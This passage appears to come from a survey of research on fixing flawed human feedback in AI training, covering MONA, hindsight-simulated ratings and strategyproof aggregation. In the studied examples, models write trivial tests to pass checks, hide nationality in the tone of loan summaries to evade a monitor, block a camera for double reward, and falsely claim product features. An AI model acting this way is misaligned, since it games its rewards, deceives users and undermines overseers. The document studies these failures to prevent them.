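A simpler way to remove some of the reward for influence is to stop later rewards from counting towards earlier actions. *MONA*, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies this to language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each step on its own score:

score of a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval of its likely future usefulness

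Ordinary reinforcement learning replaces the approval with the later rewards that the agent goes on to collect.

Suppose a shopping assistant can use its first turn to disparage other sources of advice instead of replying honestly. The user rates that turn 2 instead of 3, but then trusts the assistant more and rates the next turn 5 instead of 3. Ordinary training favours the tactic because its ratings total 7, compared with 6 for the honest reply. MONA scores the first turn separately, so it favours the honest reply, rated 3, over the tactic, rated 2, unless an overseer mistakes the tactic for a useful step.

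The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, in two tasks of two steps each. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program. It earned reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and then for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA and the same feedback, the model earned less reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting was rather artificial, because the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

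In the second task, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each application from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, then used the tone to decide. The monitor almost never flagged this. After training with MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information.

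Approval has to be based on what the overseer expects to happen, not on what actually happens. When the researchers instead based it on the decision a frozen copy of the model later made, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy acted on it. Poor forecasts also cause problems. In a small grid world, an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. The noisier its approval signal, the further ahead it had to look to complete the task, and agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera.

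MONA does not address influence that earns reward within a single step, so it does not prevent sycophantic replies. The agent still has an incentive to sway whoever gives the approval. It will also not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues considered the risks from the systems of early 2025 limited, so they did not recommend MONA for those systems and presented it as preparation for more capable ones. The language-model results are good evidence that the method blocks two-step schemes, but they do not show how much it would reduce performance on tasks with hundreds of steps.

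### Letting raters see the outcome first

A rater who scores advice straight after reading it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself shapes the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, have the rater score the advice after seeing what it led to. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could harm people, so a language model simulates the user's decision and its outcome. The name stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation". Liang and colleagues compare two quantities:

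foresight value = Σ P(state | the rater's beliefs after the conversation) × U(state)

hindsight value = Σ P(state | the simulator's information) × U(state)

U is the benefit the person can expect in a given state of the world, and the sums run over states. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the rater too optimistic, but it cannot raise the hindsight value this way if the simulator works out the outcome without relying on the chatbot's claims. This holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, although its errors may still train the chatbot to give bad advice. Modelling what raters can see would leave them uninformed and correct for their missing information afterwards, whereas hindsight gives them some of that information.

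In the main test, a shopping chatbot had access to the features of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer's utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, such as 8K resolution, and 0 for buying nothing. Buying a suitable product had a utility of up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper one would also have been suitable. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 comparisons per task, using a larger language model as the judge. With immediate ratings, the chatbot's satisfaction scores rose during training while its customers' true utility fell below zero. For example, it learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together.

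Two hundred people then shopped with one of two versions of the Llama-3 assistant and rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
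| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most because people who saw only the conversation could not tell the misleading assistant from the honest one, so more raters or more careful averaging would not have helped. The experiment was an easy case for hindsight, though, because participants chose from scripted questions, the assistant's replies were written in advance, and one fact settled whether a purchase was a success. Training on shopping alone did little to reduce sycophancy in general. On a separate test where lower is better, the hindsight model scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 before training and 0.700 after training on immediate ratings.

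Hindsight corrects mistaken predictions but not changed preferences. Bob would still approve of his conversion after seeing all its consequences, as he does under the final-reward objective.

Hindsight feedback also conflicts with MONA, which requires approval that does not depend on outcomes. The MONA paper cites RLHS and argues that future superhuman systems would be safer with foresight approval, combined with other methods to address single-step problems. Its loan experiment supports this for cases where an agent can send signals to whatever produces the outcome. But a shopping assistant cannot change a television's resolution, and in that setting the human study clearly favours hindsight. The better choice depends on whether the agent could tamper with the outcome or with the record of it that the rater sees.

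### Teaching raters to answer as the model expects

Well-informed raters may still answer a different question from the one the learner assumes. Researchers usually address this by improving the response model, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change the raters' answers without changing the preferences behind them.

Researchers taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game, then asked them to compare pairs of short clips, aiming to bring their answers closer to one of three preference models. The partial return model scores a clip by the reward earned within it. The regret model scores it by how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. The change in expected return model adds the reward earned in the clip to the change in how much someone could still earn afterwards. This third model matches the regret model when actions have predictable results, but differs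 when luck plays a part. For example, buying a lottery ticket that happens to win is a poor decision with a good result, so it scores badly by regret and well by change in expected return.

Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it, and some of them then judged clips from a new spaceship game with different rewards. Another group had no special training and only saw a differently worded question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage participants to judge by partial return, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage them to judge by regret, which path reflected better decision-making. They also reworded the question in a game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, where "Which path do you prefer to start with?"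 was meant to encourage participants to judge by change in expected return.

The researchers judged the learned rewards by how often a van that maximised them drove almost optimally.

| Change | Target model | People with and without the change | Answers closer to the target? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity shown on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Yes |
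| Training, same game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |
| New question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |
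| New question, game with chance | Regret | 10, 10 | No clear effect | Mixed |

Showing the quantity on screen proves that people's answers can move, but it can't be used in practice because nobody knows the true rewards needed to calculate it. The other methods are usable, but they were tested on small groups. Training people to calculate regret did not carry over to the new game, perhaps because it was tiring. Those participants reported more trouble concentrating and following the model than people trained on partial return. They also had less room to improve, because in the new game the answers of people without this training already fitted regret better than the answers of people trained on partial return fitted partial return. The question about which path to start with unintentionally moved answers significantly towards regret.

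Teaching people to follow a preference model can improve the evidence or only make their answers fit the model, depending on which model they learn. When people learned to use partial return in the same game, the model predicted their answers better but learned worse rewards from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial return. If the clips are the same length, that model cannot distinguish a van that should hurry from one that should never arrive, so people who follow it closely leave out information that their ordinary answers would have contained. Training people to use regret in the new game led to better rewards but no better fit. A closer fit therefore doesn't by itself show that the evidence has improved.

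The researchers could check the rewards only because they had taught those rewards to the participants. Real preferences can't be checked this way, and a rater who has learned to count only certain things will leave out whatever else she cares about. Asking her a clearer question seems less risky than training her to apply a formula, because she still uses her own judgement and knows what her answer will mean. Asking a clearer question resembles the office-supplies game, where the human does better by allowing for how the robot will interpret her.

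The immediate use for chatbots is limited because most RLHF for language models treats a reply as a single step, and in that case the three models make much the same predictions. The choice between them would matter more if people compared whole conversations or long tasks.

### Raters who gain by misreporting

People who understand how a system learns can also use that knowledge to their own advantage. Suppose three raters compare two kinds of reply, A and B. Rater 1 prefers A by 1 point, and the other two each prefer B by 1 point. The algorithm estimates these differences from their answers and chooses the kind with the higher total, so honest answers give B a lead of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Rater 1 would honestly choose A in 73% of comparisons. If Rater 1 instead chooses A in 95%, the algorithm infers a preference of 3 points and A wins by 1, which leaves Rater 1 a point better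 off and each of the others a point worse off.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences reward this kind of exaggeration. For one method, they prove that a single dishonest rater can reduce the group's average benefit from nearly the maximum to almost nothing. In their example, the rater disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. More data does not help, because the algorithm only estimates the false preference more precisely.

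A method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. In the example with two kinds of reply, giving each rater one vote would make the method strategyproof, since Rater 1 could not vote for A more than once. With more options, a theorem from voting theory by Gibbard and Satterthwaite shows that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options.

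Both kinds of rule can serve the group badly. Suppose a system always follows the same one of ten raters, who values option X at 1 and option Y at 0.99, while the other nine value X at 0 and Y at 1. The system chooses X, which has an average value of 0.1 across the ten raters, although Y's average is 0.999. In general, with k raters, guaranteeing honesty can limit the average benefit to 1/k of the best possible, however much data there is. This is a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

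To avoid that drawback, Kleine Buening and colleagues settle for making dishonesty nearly useless. Their algorithm fits a separate reward function to each rater's answers and takes the median weight for each feature instead of the average. To allow for estimation error, it chooses the policy whose worst result across the plausible weights is best. In the example, the raters' preferences for A over B are 1, −1 and −1, so the median is −1. If Rater 1 exaggerates to 3, the median is still −1 and B still wins.

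The most a rater can gain by lying is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers each rater gives, so four times as many answers from each would halve it. The guarantee on quality is harder to meet, because adding raters reduces one part of the possible loss but increases another unless each rater gives many more answers. Doubling the number of raters requires about four times as many answers from each to keep that second part constant. The comparisons each rater sees must also cover the whole range of possible behaviour.

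The guarantees also require that the system can vary every feature independently. This may not be possible with real replies, since a reply that disagrees with someone is hard to make as pleasing as one that agrees. Using the median also treats strong feeling the same as exaggeration. If Rater 1 honestly preferred A by 5 points, A would have the higher total, but B would still win under the median.

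How often raters try to steer a system may depend on what they stand to gain. A hired worker who will never use the finished system has little to gain, while someone rating answers about their own political cause may have a lot. Experiments cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in which people overrode their own judgement to shape a learning system, suggest that people can also do this for unselfish reasons.

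### The repairs compared

The claims in the second column are that preferences are fixed, that reports reflect them, and that the learner's response model is correct.

| Repair | Claim it protects | Evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Reports reflect preferences | A proof, and a fall in tampering from 18% to 6% of episodes in a simulated world with computed approval | An action can raise its own score, as flattery does. Supervisors have to judge actions they never see. |
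| Path-specific objectives | Preferences are fixed, in that the system gains nothing by changing them | Slower preference drift in a simulated recommender | Preferences can change as a side effect. Designers need a causal model and a default. |
| MONA | Preferences are fixed and reports reflect them, where influence would pay off only in later steps | No multi-step cheating in two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash and one grid world | A single reply can still mislead or flatter. The system may miss good strategies that overseers do not understand. |
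| Hindsight feedback | Reports reflect preferences | Higher utility and less regret among 200 people using a small shopping assistant | People may sincerely approve because the system changed them. An agent may tamper with outcomes. |
| Training or prompting raters | The response model is correct | Answers moved towards the target in most tests, with 9 to 43 people per group | Answers can fit the model better and still teach worse rewards. |
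| Median of separately fitted rewards | Reports reflect preferences, where raters could gain by lying | Proofs under restrictive conditions | The median can overrule honest strong preferences. Each rater has to give many answers. |
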